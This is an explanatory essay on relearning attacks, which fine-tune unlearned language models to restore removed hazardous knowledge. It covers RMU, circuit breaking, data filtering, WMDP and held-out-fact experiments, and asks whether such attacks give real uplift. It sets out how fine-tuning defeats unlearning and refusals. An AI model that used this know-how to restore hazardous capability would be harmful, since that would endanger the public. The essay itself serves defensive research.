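# Whether relearning attacks on language models show real uplift for attackers

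## Removing hazardous knowledge, relearning it, and measuring uplift

A relearning attack fine-tunes a language model to restore knowledge that its developers removed. Researchers use these attacks to test whether a model has lost its hazardous knowledge, meaning information that could help someone cause mass harm. In the simplest version, a researcher fine-tunes the model on hazardous documents and finds that it answers hazardous questions again. Unlearning researchers usually count this as a failure of the removal. But a real attacker must already have the documents and could simply read them, so it is unclear whether the attacker gains anything from the model. This matters most to developers who want to publish a model for anyone to download and who argue that it is safe because it lacks the knowledge an attacker would need.

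Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numerical parameters, or weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, narrower set of texts. It takes far less computing power, and organisations routinely use it, for example to fit a model to their own documents. A developer who keeps the weights private can screen what users ask and what the model returns. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can neither screen its use nor recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this freedom to modify the defining challenge for the safety of open models. EleutherAI, which co-led the experiments, adds in a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance* that users can fine-tune away a model's trained refusals.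 This is why researchers are interested in removing the knowledge itself.

### Ways of taking knowledge out

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the unwanted documents. Such retraining is rarely practical, and *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual methods as approximations that try to produce the same behaviour with far less computation.

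RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, shows what such an update does. It works on the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a text. The developer supplies a forget set of hazardous documents and a retain set of harmless ones, and fine-tunes the model to minimise a two-part loss at one chosen layer:

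$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2$$

Here $M(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed in advance, $c$ sets the size of the target, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers process poorly. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

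On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous-biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to guessing. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but accuracy on its virology questions halved, so the method also removed much legitimate science. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers on the model's activations and could barely extract the missing answers. They still conceded that "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because the update alters only three layers. Latent knowledge is knowledge that remains in the weights although the model does not show it, and much of the dispute over relearning is about how much of it each method leaves behind.

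Circuit breaking is a related post-training method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text. The developer trains small add-on matrices at several layers to keep activations on benign text unchanged and to turn activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers receive none of the information that lay along it. O'Brien and colleagues chose it as their main comparison because earlier benchmarking had ranked it best at withstanding modification.

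In data filtering, the developer leaves chosen material out of the pretraining data. Only someone who pretrains a model can do this, and Li and colleagues pointed out the obvious weakness that an adversary may put the information back by fine-tuning. Still, a well-filtered model has little or no knowledge of the material to recover, whereas a model that learned it and then had it suppressed by a post-training method may still have some.

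### The WMDP benchmark

To check these methods, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that does not spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues built the standard one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25% on average. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The project cost over $200,000.

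The questions are a proxy because their writers avoided the dangerous facts themselves and asked about knowledge that leads to them, is closely related to them or forms part of them. One biology question, for instance, asks which viral vectors work in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene-therapy researcher would need to know. This approach assumes that a model without the surrounding knowledge will probably lack the dangerous facts as well.

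Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. The first claim is less reliable for unlearned models, which may score low because they fail to show knowledge they still store. The benchmark also leaves out materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Li and colleagues answer the objection that these are the real bottleneck by arguing that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease it, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. This is a fair reason to measure knowledge, but a knowledge score still does not measure the ability to cause harm.

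O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model can do far better than chance without knowing any biology. They therefore used two cleaner subsets. One contains the 868 questions left after they removed those that three other models could answer correctly from the answer choices alone. The other has 1,076 questions in a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

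WMDP comes with its own collections of text. The biology forget set consists of scientific papers, including those the question writers worked from. Researchers use this set to remove knowledge and often use it again for the relearning attack. The practice continues in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which proposes a different way to evaluate unlearning but still reports WMDP accuracy, the format most papers in the field use, and runs a relearning attack.

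### The Deep Ignorance models

Most relearning experiments start from a model that another group pretrained on data it hasn't released. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained their own models. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then a final 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. One version was trained on all of this data, while the others were trained on what remained after filtering, with slightly more than one pass to reach the same total. Since the architecture and training settings were identical, any difference in biological knowledge between two versions must come from the data.

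The filter looked for text related to the WMDP biology topics. It first checked each document against roughly 6,000 terms that another language model had extracted from the forget set. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The rest were flagged, and in the full pipeline a small classifier then selected which of them to remove. The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Even the full pipeline increased training compute by less than 1%.

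On the cloze questions, the filtered models scored at about chance, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no degradation in unrelated abilities. They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Their models therefore include one that learned the material, the same model with its use of the material suppressed, and others that were trained on very little of it. A filtered model can serve as a control model, a comparison model that receives the same fine-tuning but had not learned the material. This control is slightly imperfect because no filter catches everything.

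These models are deliberately weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on the public WMDP biology questions, did not train them as chatbots, and spent the remaining budget on filtering experiments. The models are useful for studying where knowledge comes from, but they provide little direct evidence of what a frontier model could do for an attacker.

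### Three kinds of fine-tuning data

A report that a model "relearned" hazardous knowledge means very different things depending on what was in the fine-tuning data. To illustrate this with a harmless case, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on the Harry Potter novels and related discussion, applied an unlearning method to the same text, and then asked it which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model answered "Emily". The table extends their example to all three kinds of data, where "hazardous" means whatever the developer removed.

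| Kind of data | What it contains | When the test answer is "Hermione Granger" |
|---|---|---|
| Full hazardous data | The knowledge on which the researcher then tests the model | Passages in which Hermione Granger campaigns for the house-elves |
| Partial hazardous data | Some of the removed facts, but not the tested ones | Passages from the novels without any sentence that contains "Hermione" or "Granger" |
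| Benign data | No hazardous content; either unrelated to the subject or public and loosely related | An encyclopedia article on steam engines, or a general article on boarding-school fiction that does not name her |

If an unlearned model is fine-tuned on the full hazardous data, a correct answer afterwards is ambiguous. Fine-tuning may have recovered knowledge the model still had, or it may have taught the model the answer, as it would have taught a model that had never seen the material. Hu and colleagues use "relearning" only when the new data is insufficient to supply the removed content, and call the other case "learning". In common usage, "relearning attack" covers both.

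Fine-tuning on only part of the hazardous data removes most of the ambiguity about where a correct answer came from. The researcher leaves some of the removed facts out of the fine-tuning data and tests the model only on those, so it can't simply repeat an answer from the data. The model could still guess correctly or infer the answer from hints in the other passages, so Hu and colleagues checked that their fine-tuning text alone was not enough to infer the missing name. Researchers can also check with a control model. Fine-tuning on benign data goes further, because an attacker who succeeds with it needs no hazardous documents.

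Real datasets do not always fit these categories. Hu and colleagues note that an earlier experiment used the first three Harry Potter books for fine-tuning, even though those books directly answer some of the test questions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses a similar division into "forget", "forget-relevant" and "forget-irrelevant" samples, but its "forget" samples may or may not contain the answer to a given test question. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on the entire WMDP biology forget set, they were using full hazardous data, or close to it, because the test questions came from the papers in that set. Their runs on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, used benign data.

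### Uplift and its baseline

All of these experiments end in a score on test questions. Uplift is about a person. It is the increase in an attacker's chance of success due to the model, compared with the resources the attacker would have without it:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{baseline resources and model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{baseline resources alone})$$

Not all writers define uplift this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives its most common meaning in AI evaluation as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas the formula above uses their difference. The ratio and the difference can rank attackers in opposite orders. If one attacker's chance of success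 rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and another's from 40% to 50%, the first has the larger ratio (2 versus 1.25) but the smaller gain (0.1 versus 10 percentage points). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly notes that states and equally well-resourced groups may get less relative uplift because they start from a high baseline, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms once they combine it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

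For relearning, though, the measured uplift depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical example, an attacker with only an internet connection has a 1% chance of success. A collection of hazardous documents would raise it to 4%, and fine-tuning a stripped model on those documents and then consulting it would raise it to 4.5%. The documents and model together add 3.5 percentage points over the internet alone, but the model adds only half a point over the documents, so crediting it with the rest would be a mistake. The model's true contribution could also be much larger than half a point if it explains or troubleshoots in ways that documents cannot, and a benchmark score is not enough to determine its size.

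Existing practice is mostly to use public resources as the baseline. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had participants carry out a common but complex laboratory task, some with an AI system and the internet and others with the internet alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and criticizes the developer for not specifying how much uplift is material. Under that wording, the baseline should also include other open-weight models that the attacker could download instead. It does not include a private collection of hazardous documents, which an attacker would need for fine-tuning on full hazardous data.

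*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that a trial specify the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the counterfactual. A relearning experiment by itself specifies only the AI system. To infer uplift from a recovered WMDP score, a researcher also has to specify who the attacker is and what they already have. Critics of relearning tests argue that an attacker who has the full hazardous data gains little.

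## The case that an attacker who already holds the data gains little

The argument concerns relearning attacks that use full hazardous data, and it needs no experiment. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. An attacker can fine-tune a model on full hazardous data only if they hold that data.
2. The data contains all the hazardous knowledge that the model shows after the fine-tuning.
3. The attacker would still hold the data if the model did not exist, so the data is part of the baseline.
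4. A model that repeats what is in the data gives the attacker nothing that they could not get from the data itself.

The relearned model therefore does not change the attacker's chance of success, and the uplift is zero. A more cautious version of the argument says the uplift is small, since a model may save some searching. Neither conclusion depends on how well the model relearns. It could answer every WMDP biology question correctly and still add nothing if the attacker already had the answers.

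The uplift formula shows what this would mean for unlearning. The table gives invented chances of success for two attackers, assuming all four premises are true.

| Attacker | No model | Stripped model, fine-tuned if the attacker is able to | Original model, before the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the full hazardous data | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Has only public resources | 1% | 1% | 3% |

An attacker who already holds the data gets an uplift of 6% − 6% = 0 from either model. An attacker with only public resources would gain 3% − 1% = 2 percentage points from the original model and nothing from the stripped one, so removing the knowledge eliminates that gain. This second attacker cannot run the relearning attack because they lack the data. The attack works only for someone the removal would not have stopped anyway, so on these numbers its success in a laboratory is no reason to think less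 of the unlearning method.

### Who has made the argument

Few authors defend this position at length. It appears mostly in footnotes, threat models (statements of what an attacker has and can do) and informal posts. Writers reach it for different reasons.

Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, comes closest to stating this case explicitly. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, his series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, he recalls that in summer 2025 he "softly argued against fine-tuning being a big deal". His reason was that models at the time gave no obvious uplift to attackers who already had search tools or relevant data. He now worries that *Deep Ignorance* presented data filtering too favorably.

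O'Brien and colleagues make this point in a footnote, but only about search tools. They write that where an attacker can give a model a search tool, the model is "likely to offer limited uplift", because a person could use the same tool directly. Their experiment tested whether a filtered model could use hazardous knowledge supplied in its prompt rather than learned in training. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial language model, write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the WMDP biology forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the passage.

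The test fits that reading better than the footnote says. The questions had to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so an attacker could answer them without the model by reading one paragraph. Fine-tuning is different because the data for a relearning attack may run to tens of thousands of papers, while a search tool returns a short passage relevant to the question.

Li and colleagues also set relearning aside, but for a reason that has little to do with uplift. They designed unlearning for models served through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without holding its weights. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model this way, so an attacker could upload hazardous documents and have the provider train on them. Li and colleagues argue that the provider can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and immediately before serving the model, removing whatever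 the attacker taught it. For this reason, they say that fine-tuning after unlearning "is not covered by our threat model." Their argument applies whether or not the uploaded documents were already useful to the attacker.

That protection depends on the provider repeating the unlearning after every fine-tuning job. In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (2024), the first version of *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues consider the opposite order, in which a customer fine-tunes an already unlearned model through the API and then queries it. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) claims only that relearning is harder through an API, particularly if the provider restricts fine-tuning or monitors queries.

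None of this helps with open-weight models. Li and colleagues state that unlearning on WMDP does not address relearning in such models, and they report in an appendix that fine-tuning an unlearned Mistral-7B model on a cybersecurity corpus restored its score. The appendix text calls this corpus the retain set, but the chart caption calls it the forget set. The forget set consists of passages on offensive techniques, so fine-tuning on it would be an attack with full hazardous data or something close to it. The retain set came from searches on subjects such as databases and operating systems. If the model was fine-tuned on that set, the attacker needed no hazardous documents, and the critics' argument does not apply to the result.

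Later unlearning papers make very different assumptions about what the attacker holds. *FIT to Forget* (2026) calls an attacker with the entire forget set the worst case, but excludes that case because the forget set is private. The critics discount the same attacker for almost the opposite reason, that the attacker already has all the data. The attacker in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) has only a small subset of the forget set and no copy of the original model. *Beyond Forgetting* gives the attacker all or part of the unlearning data and full access to the original model's weights. This assumption makes sense for studying what unlearning did to the weights, and one of the paper's attacks compares the activations of the original and unlearned models. But a real attacker with the original model could simply query it instead of relearning anything, so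 unlearning would prevent nothing.

### When the training data contains the answers

Unlearning researchers also question what the experiment shows about the model. In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues criticized earlier relearning studies for not examining how the fine-tuning data related to the test questions, so a high score might reflect new learning instead of recovery. One of those studies, for example, removed material covered by the MMLU exam and then fine-tuned the model on a public set of questions and answers.

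Showing that a model retained supposedly removed knowledge settles a question about the unlearning method, but not whether relearning gives an attacker uplift. A model could have kept every removed fact and still offer nothing to an attacker who has a complete set of documents. Conversely, a model that kept none of those facts could learn them all from the attacker's documents and then help by explaining them.

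When the answers can't be kept out of the data, a control model can separate recovery from fresh learning. The researcher gives the unlearned model and the control the same fine-tuning, tests both before and after, and subtracts:

$$\text{recovery} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $U$ is the score of the unlearned model and $C$ is the score of the control. In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's score from 30% to 60%. If the control also goes from 30% to 60%, the data alone was enough to produce the whole gain, and the experiment gives no evidence of latent knowledge. If the control reaches only 35%, the obvious explanation for the other 25 points is knowledge left in the unlearned model's weights. With enough training on data that contains every answer, both models may reach the same high score, so researchers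 need to compare them during training as well as at the end.

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments compared models that had never learned the material, because it was filtered from their training data, with models defended after training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the biology forget set for two passes, or 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They ran the attack four times, twice by updating all the weights and twice by training small add-on matrices. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences did. If the filtered models are treated as a control, this suggests that much of what the circuit-broken model quickly regained was knowledge it already had, because the filtered models could not match it on the same data.

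A control also corrects for score gains that don't come from knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the forget set with incorrect biology, hoping that false information would protect a model better than no information. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Wrong biology should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text attuned the models to biological concepts and helped them exploit shortcuts in the test. Without a control, a researcher could easily mistake the same effect in an unlearned model for returning knowledge.

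The comparison assumes that the two models differ only in what they learned. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this for the *Deep Ignorance* models and attributes their tamper resistance to parameterization, the way the weights represent what the model computes. To see how this could happen, suppose a program stores $v = 10w$ instead of a single weight $w$, and divides by ten whenever it uses the number. The outputs would be identical, but one step of plain gradient descent, the basic algorithm for training such models, would change $w$ by only a hundredth as much. The paper reports that changing the parameterization of the unfiltered model, which did learn the material, easily reproduces the filtered model's apparent resistance.

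If this is right, slow relearning is weak evidence that a model stores little, and the gap between an unlearned model and its control may partly reflect how fast each changes under training. *Deep Ignorance* reports one result that does not depend on this comparison. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on WikiText, circuit breaking also failed quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not move. General encyclopedia articles are a very unlikely source for the tested facts, so the knowledge must have been in the circuit-broken model's weights already.

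### Where the premises can fail

The weakest premise is that a model gives its owner nothing that the data does not, because a person can hold documents without being able to use them. The biology forget set has 24,453 documents, or about 150 million tokens. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person would need more than three years to read it full-time, and a novice would not understand much of it.

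A defender of the argument can reply that the attacker can search the collection and read only the relevant pages. This is a good reply for isolated facts, which are mostly what relearning experiments test. It is weaker when the attacker does not know what to search for, or needs an explanation of why something went wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions do not show whether a model would give its information in a helpful and timely way while someone plans or carries out an attack, so a recovered WMDP score does not settle whether an attacker who already holds the data gains much from the model.

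The attacker's data may also be incomplete. Suppose an attacker has only a third of the relevant papers and fine-tunes an unlearned model on them. If the model then shows only what is in those papers, the attacker has gained nothing and the argument holds. If the fine-tuning also restores facts from the other two-thirds, the model has given the attacker new knowledge. A well-filtered model is less likely to do this, although it can still combine the attacker's papers with its general knowledge of biology. The argument is therefore more convincing for filtered models, even though critics mostly direct it at tests of unlearning.

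It is also not obvious that the data belongs in the baseline, though there is a fair case that it does for the material behind WMDP. The papers in the biology forget set come from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and Li and colleagues say that many of the questions came from open-access papers. They also write that, in some of the areas they test, a low-skilled person could readily find most of the knowledge through routine online sources. But experts chose the papers for that collection, and an attacker who could download every one of them may not know which ones to download. Some attackers might also gather documents only because they have a model to train on them. The formula's baseline is what an attacker would have without the model, so for these attackers it excludes the documents, and the work of obtaining them counts as part of the attack.

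Finally, the argument assumes that the person who holds the data is also the one who uses the model. With open weights, these can easily be different people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that many actors could fine-tune such models on unsafe data, and that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one of them has to do it well and put the result online for others to use it. In another invented example, a specialist fine-tunes a model on their own files and gains nothing from it, but 200 other people download it, and each one's chance of success rises from 1% to 2%. The model adds two expected successes (200 × 0.01).

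Critics can answer that the specialist could have posted the files instead. If the files would have helped the 200 people just as much, and the specialist would have been just as willing to share them, the model again makes no difference. Both conditions are doubtful, because a novice may get more help from a model that answers questions than from a folder of papers, and people who would hesitate to publish hazardous documents may be less hesitant to publish a model. If the files would otherwise have stayed private, the people who download the model should be compared with people who have only public resources.

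The argument is valid if the attacker would have the data with or without the model, can find and understand what is in it without help, and is the one using the model, and if the model adds nothing useful of its own. A specialist who fine-tunes a filtered model on papers they have already read comes close to meeting all of these conditions, while a novice who downloads a model that someone else has fine-tuned meets almost none.

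## The case from held-out facts

An attacker who already has the hazardous data still gains from fine-tuning a model on it if the model then reveals facts the data doesn't contain. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the removed facts and asking about others.

Deeb and Roger's own aim was to find out whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights or only hides it. They argue for removal because hidden information is still vulnerable to fine-tuning and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Nobody can try every jailbreak, so a model that withstands the known ones may still fail against a new one. If a fact is no longer in the weights, no attack can extract it. Deeb and Roger concede that making information hard to reach could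 be enough for safety, but they worry that developers struggle to assess how hard it is to reach and tend to overestimate the difficulty.

They define removal with an example. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the answer when

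$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In other words, if the true date had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. This is impractical to calculate for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a fine-tuning test.

### How the test works

1. The researcher chooses facts that the model knows and that nobody could realistically infer from one another.
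2. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
3. They apply the unlearning method to both groups.
4. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
5. They test it on V, the held-out facts.

The fine-tuning data can't teach the held-out answers, because you can't infer the year of one event from the year of an unrelated one. But the unlearning method suppressed both sets of facts, so training that undoes the suppression for the fine-tuning facts may also undo it for the held-out facts.

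Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They built four datasets, each with 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing:

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- MMLU uses groups of exam subjects that share little information, with four groups for fine-tuning and another for testing.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test a skill and questions that were too similar to each other.
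- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model could know these, so the researchers first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

The experiments covered three unlearning methods. RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well, and the third method trains the model on incorrect answers. All three were applied to plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing one format. The main results include only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the questions they were supposed to retain.

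RMU and gradient difference substantially cut accuracy on the removed facts, and training on incorrect answers cut it less. The attack then brought accuracy on the held-out facts close to its original level on the three datasets of knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger also strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, but the attack still recovered the held-out dates.

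### What 88% means

The headline result is that the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for knowledge learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger calculate this recovery rate as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

The original model also gets the fine-tuning, so practice with the question format does not inflate the recovery rate, but guessing does. If the original model scores 70%, a model that scores 25% by guessing at random has a recovery rate of 36% (25/70), even though it has recovered none of the facts.

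Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies corrects for this. If the original model scores 70% and the attacked model 61.6%, the raw ratio is 88% but the corrected ratio is 36.6/45, or 81%. If the original scores 50% and the attacked model 44%, the raw ratio is still 88% but the corrected ratio is 19/25, or 76%. The correction lowers the ratio but doesn't change the conclusion that most of the suppressed knowledge was still there.

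Sampling error of up to 5.5 percentage points in either direction matters less, as does Deeb and Roger's choice of settings. They used the learning rate and stopping point that gave the best score on V, which a real attacker could not do without knowing the held-out answers.

### The corrected birthday experiment

The facts are most clearly independent in the Random Birthdays dataset. It is also the only dataset for which Deeb and Roger report a control model, a copy of the original that had never been trained on the birthdays. After fine-tuning on T, the control model scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above guessing.

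In the first version of the paper, the attack recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer's question then led Deeb and Roger to find that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment, the recovery rate fell below 35% for both gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so this is little recovery. The rate remained high after RMU, however.

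The failed recovery could mean that the two methods removed the birthdays, or that the test can't detect hidden knowledge of this kind. Another experiment makes the second explanation less likely. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

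Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, an unlearning method may remove recently learned facts but only hide what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts would then overestimate how well it works on hazardous knowledge, most of which comes from pretraining. However, the evidence for this difference comes from one dataset, whose facts were both artificial and recently learned, so it is unclear which property made them easier to remove.

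### Why other facts come back

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose that unlearning leaves the facts in place and adds a single "inhibitor" that suppresses all of them in the relevant context. Fine-tuning on any of the facts removes the inhibitor and so restores the rest. If so, a small share of the facts could be enough for an attacker, and their results with RMU support this. They split WMDP questions into four equal parts and fine-tuned an unlearned model on some of the parts. Accuracy on the other parts averaged 43% after fine-tuning on one part and 46% after fine-tuning on three, so tripling the attacker's data made little difference.

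Layered Unlearning is meant to create several inhibitors. With three groups of facts, the developer first unlearns A while training the model to retain B and C, then unlearns A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage has to suppress A without affecting B or C. If an attacker later fine-tunes the model on C, this should remove whatever suppresses C but leave the inhibitor specific to A.

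The protection works mainly in one direction. When Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on C with multiple-choice questions, accuracy on A reached 43% after ordinary RMU but only 26% after the layered version. When they fine-tuned on A, accuracy on C reached 45% after ordinary RMU and 50% after the layered version. A developer could put the most dangerous facts in A, but someone who already had some of those facts could still recover the less dangerous ones in C.

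Raw text was a stronger attack than multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning the layered model on text about C raised its accuracy on A to 36%, and text about both B and C raised it to 47%. Accuracy after ordinary RMU was 54%, so the layered model had lost most of its advantage. The layered method is also sensitive to its settings and becomes harder to use as the number of groups grows.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue instead that unlearning damages general concepts that many facts depend on, and that fine-tuning on other facts repairs those concepts. For example, an update can make "Paris" a less likely answer to a question about the capital of France by damaging the model's concept of a capital. When they unlearned the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the model also unlearned that Madrid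 is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

They compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. The attack could reverse only the unlearning that happened after the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by more than 0.1%. This fits the repair explanation and may be why Deeb and Roger, who allowed much more damage, recovered so much. CIR therefore removes from each update the patterns common to many texts, so that the update mostly changes what is specific to the unwanted facts.

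Under both explanations, the attacker recovers facts missing from their data, but a rising score means something different under each. If fine-tuning repairs general damage, part of the gain may have nothing to do with the hazardous facts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes a case in which relearning partly repaired a model that unlearning had broken, without restoring the targeted knowledge. But the three Llama-3.1-8B models that unlearning had broken in the same way stayed broken and regained at most about one percentage point.

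### The same test in 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 80% of the facts for fine-tuning and 20% held out. They also developed a defence based on principal components, the directions along which a model's activations vary, ordered from the most variation to the least. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, which many facts share, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. Their simplified theory gives the share reversed along direction $k$ as

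$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along one direction, the formula implies that it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the dominant directions out when it calculates what to change.

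The table compares RMU with their most elaborate combination, which consists of CIR, MCU and a loss function from Sondej and Yang. Each arrow runs from percent accuracy after unlearning to percent accuracy on held-out facts after the attack.

| Dataset | Original model | RMU | Combination with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
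| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

After 25 points are subtracted for guessing, the attack on RMU restored about 64% of the original accuracy in biology and 91% on the other two datasets. RMU also did much more damage to general performance, cutting the biology model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, while the combination left it at 64.5%. Xiao and colleagues report that adding MCU also reduced recovery on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

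The 2024 finding still holds for RMU, but attacks no longer recover the held-out facts from every method. It is unclear how far to trust the newer defences, because the same people designed the defence and ran the attack. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier defence meant to block harmful fine-tuning, and broke it by searching through many learning rates and training lengths. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a setting in which the attack recovers nothing from any method is not evidence of robustness. The test sets can also be tiny. Sondej and Yang report results on 112 biology questions, and if they held out a fifth of these, each question was worth more than four percentage points.

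Held-out questions don't always test independent facts. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes an attack that fine-tunes Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and holds out 255. Since WMDP contains near-duplicates and questions that use the same information, the training set may contain some of the held-out answers. The attack could also continue until accuracy passed 60%, although the original model scored only 51%. Restoring the model's original performance would not explain a score above 51%.

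### An attacker with 20 of 100 facts

To see what a held-out result means for an attacker, suppose a developer unlearns 100 independent hazardous facts from a model and an attacker has 20 of them. The attacker fine-tunes the model on those 20. A researcher fine-tunes a control model on the same 20 and tests both models on the other 80 with four-option multiple-choice questions.

Suppose the unlearned model answers 53 of the 80 questions correctly and the control answers 23. If a model knows $k$ answers and guesses the rest, it should get $k + (80-k)/4$ right. This gives $k = 44$ for the unlearned model and $k = 4$ for the control. The unlearned model has therefore added about 40 facts that the attacker did not have and that the data could not supply. If the critics were right, it would have added none.

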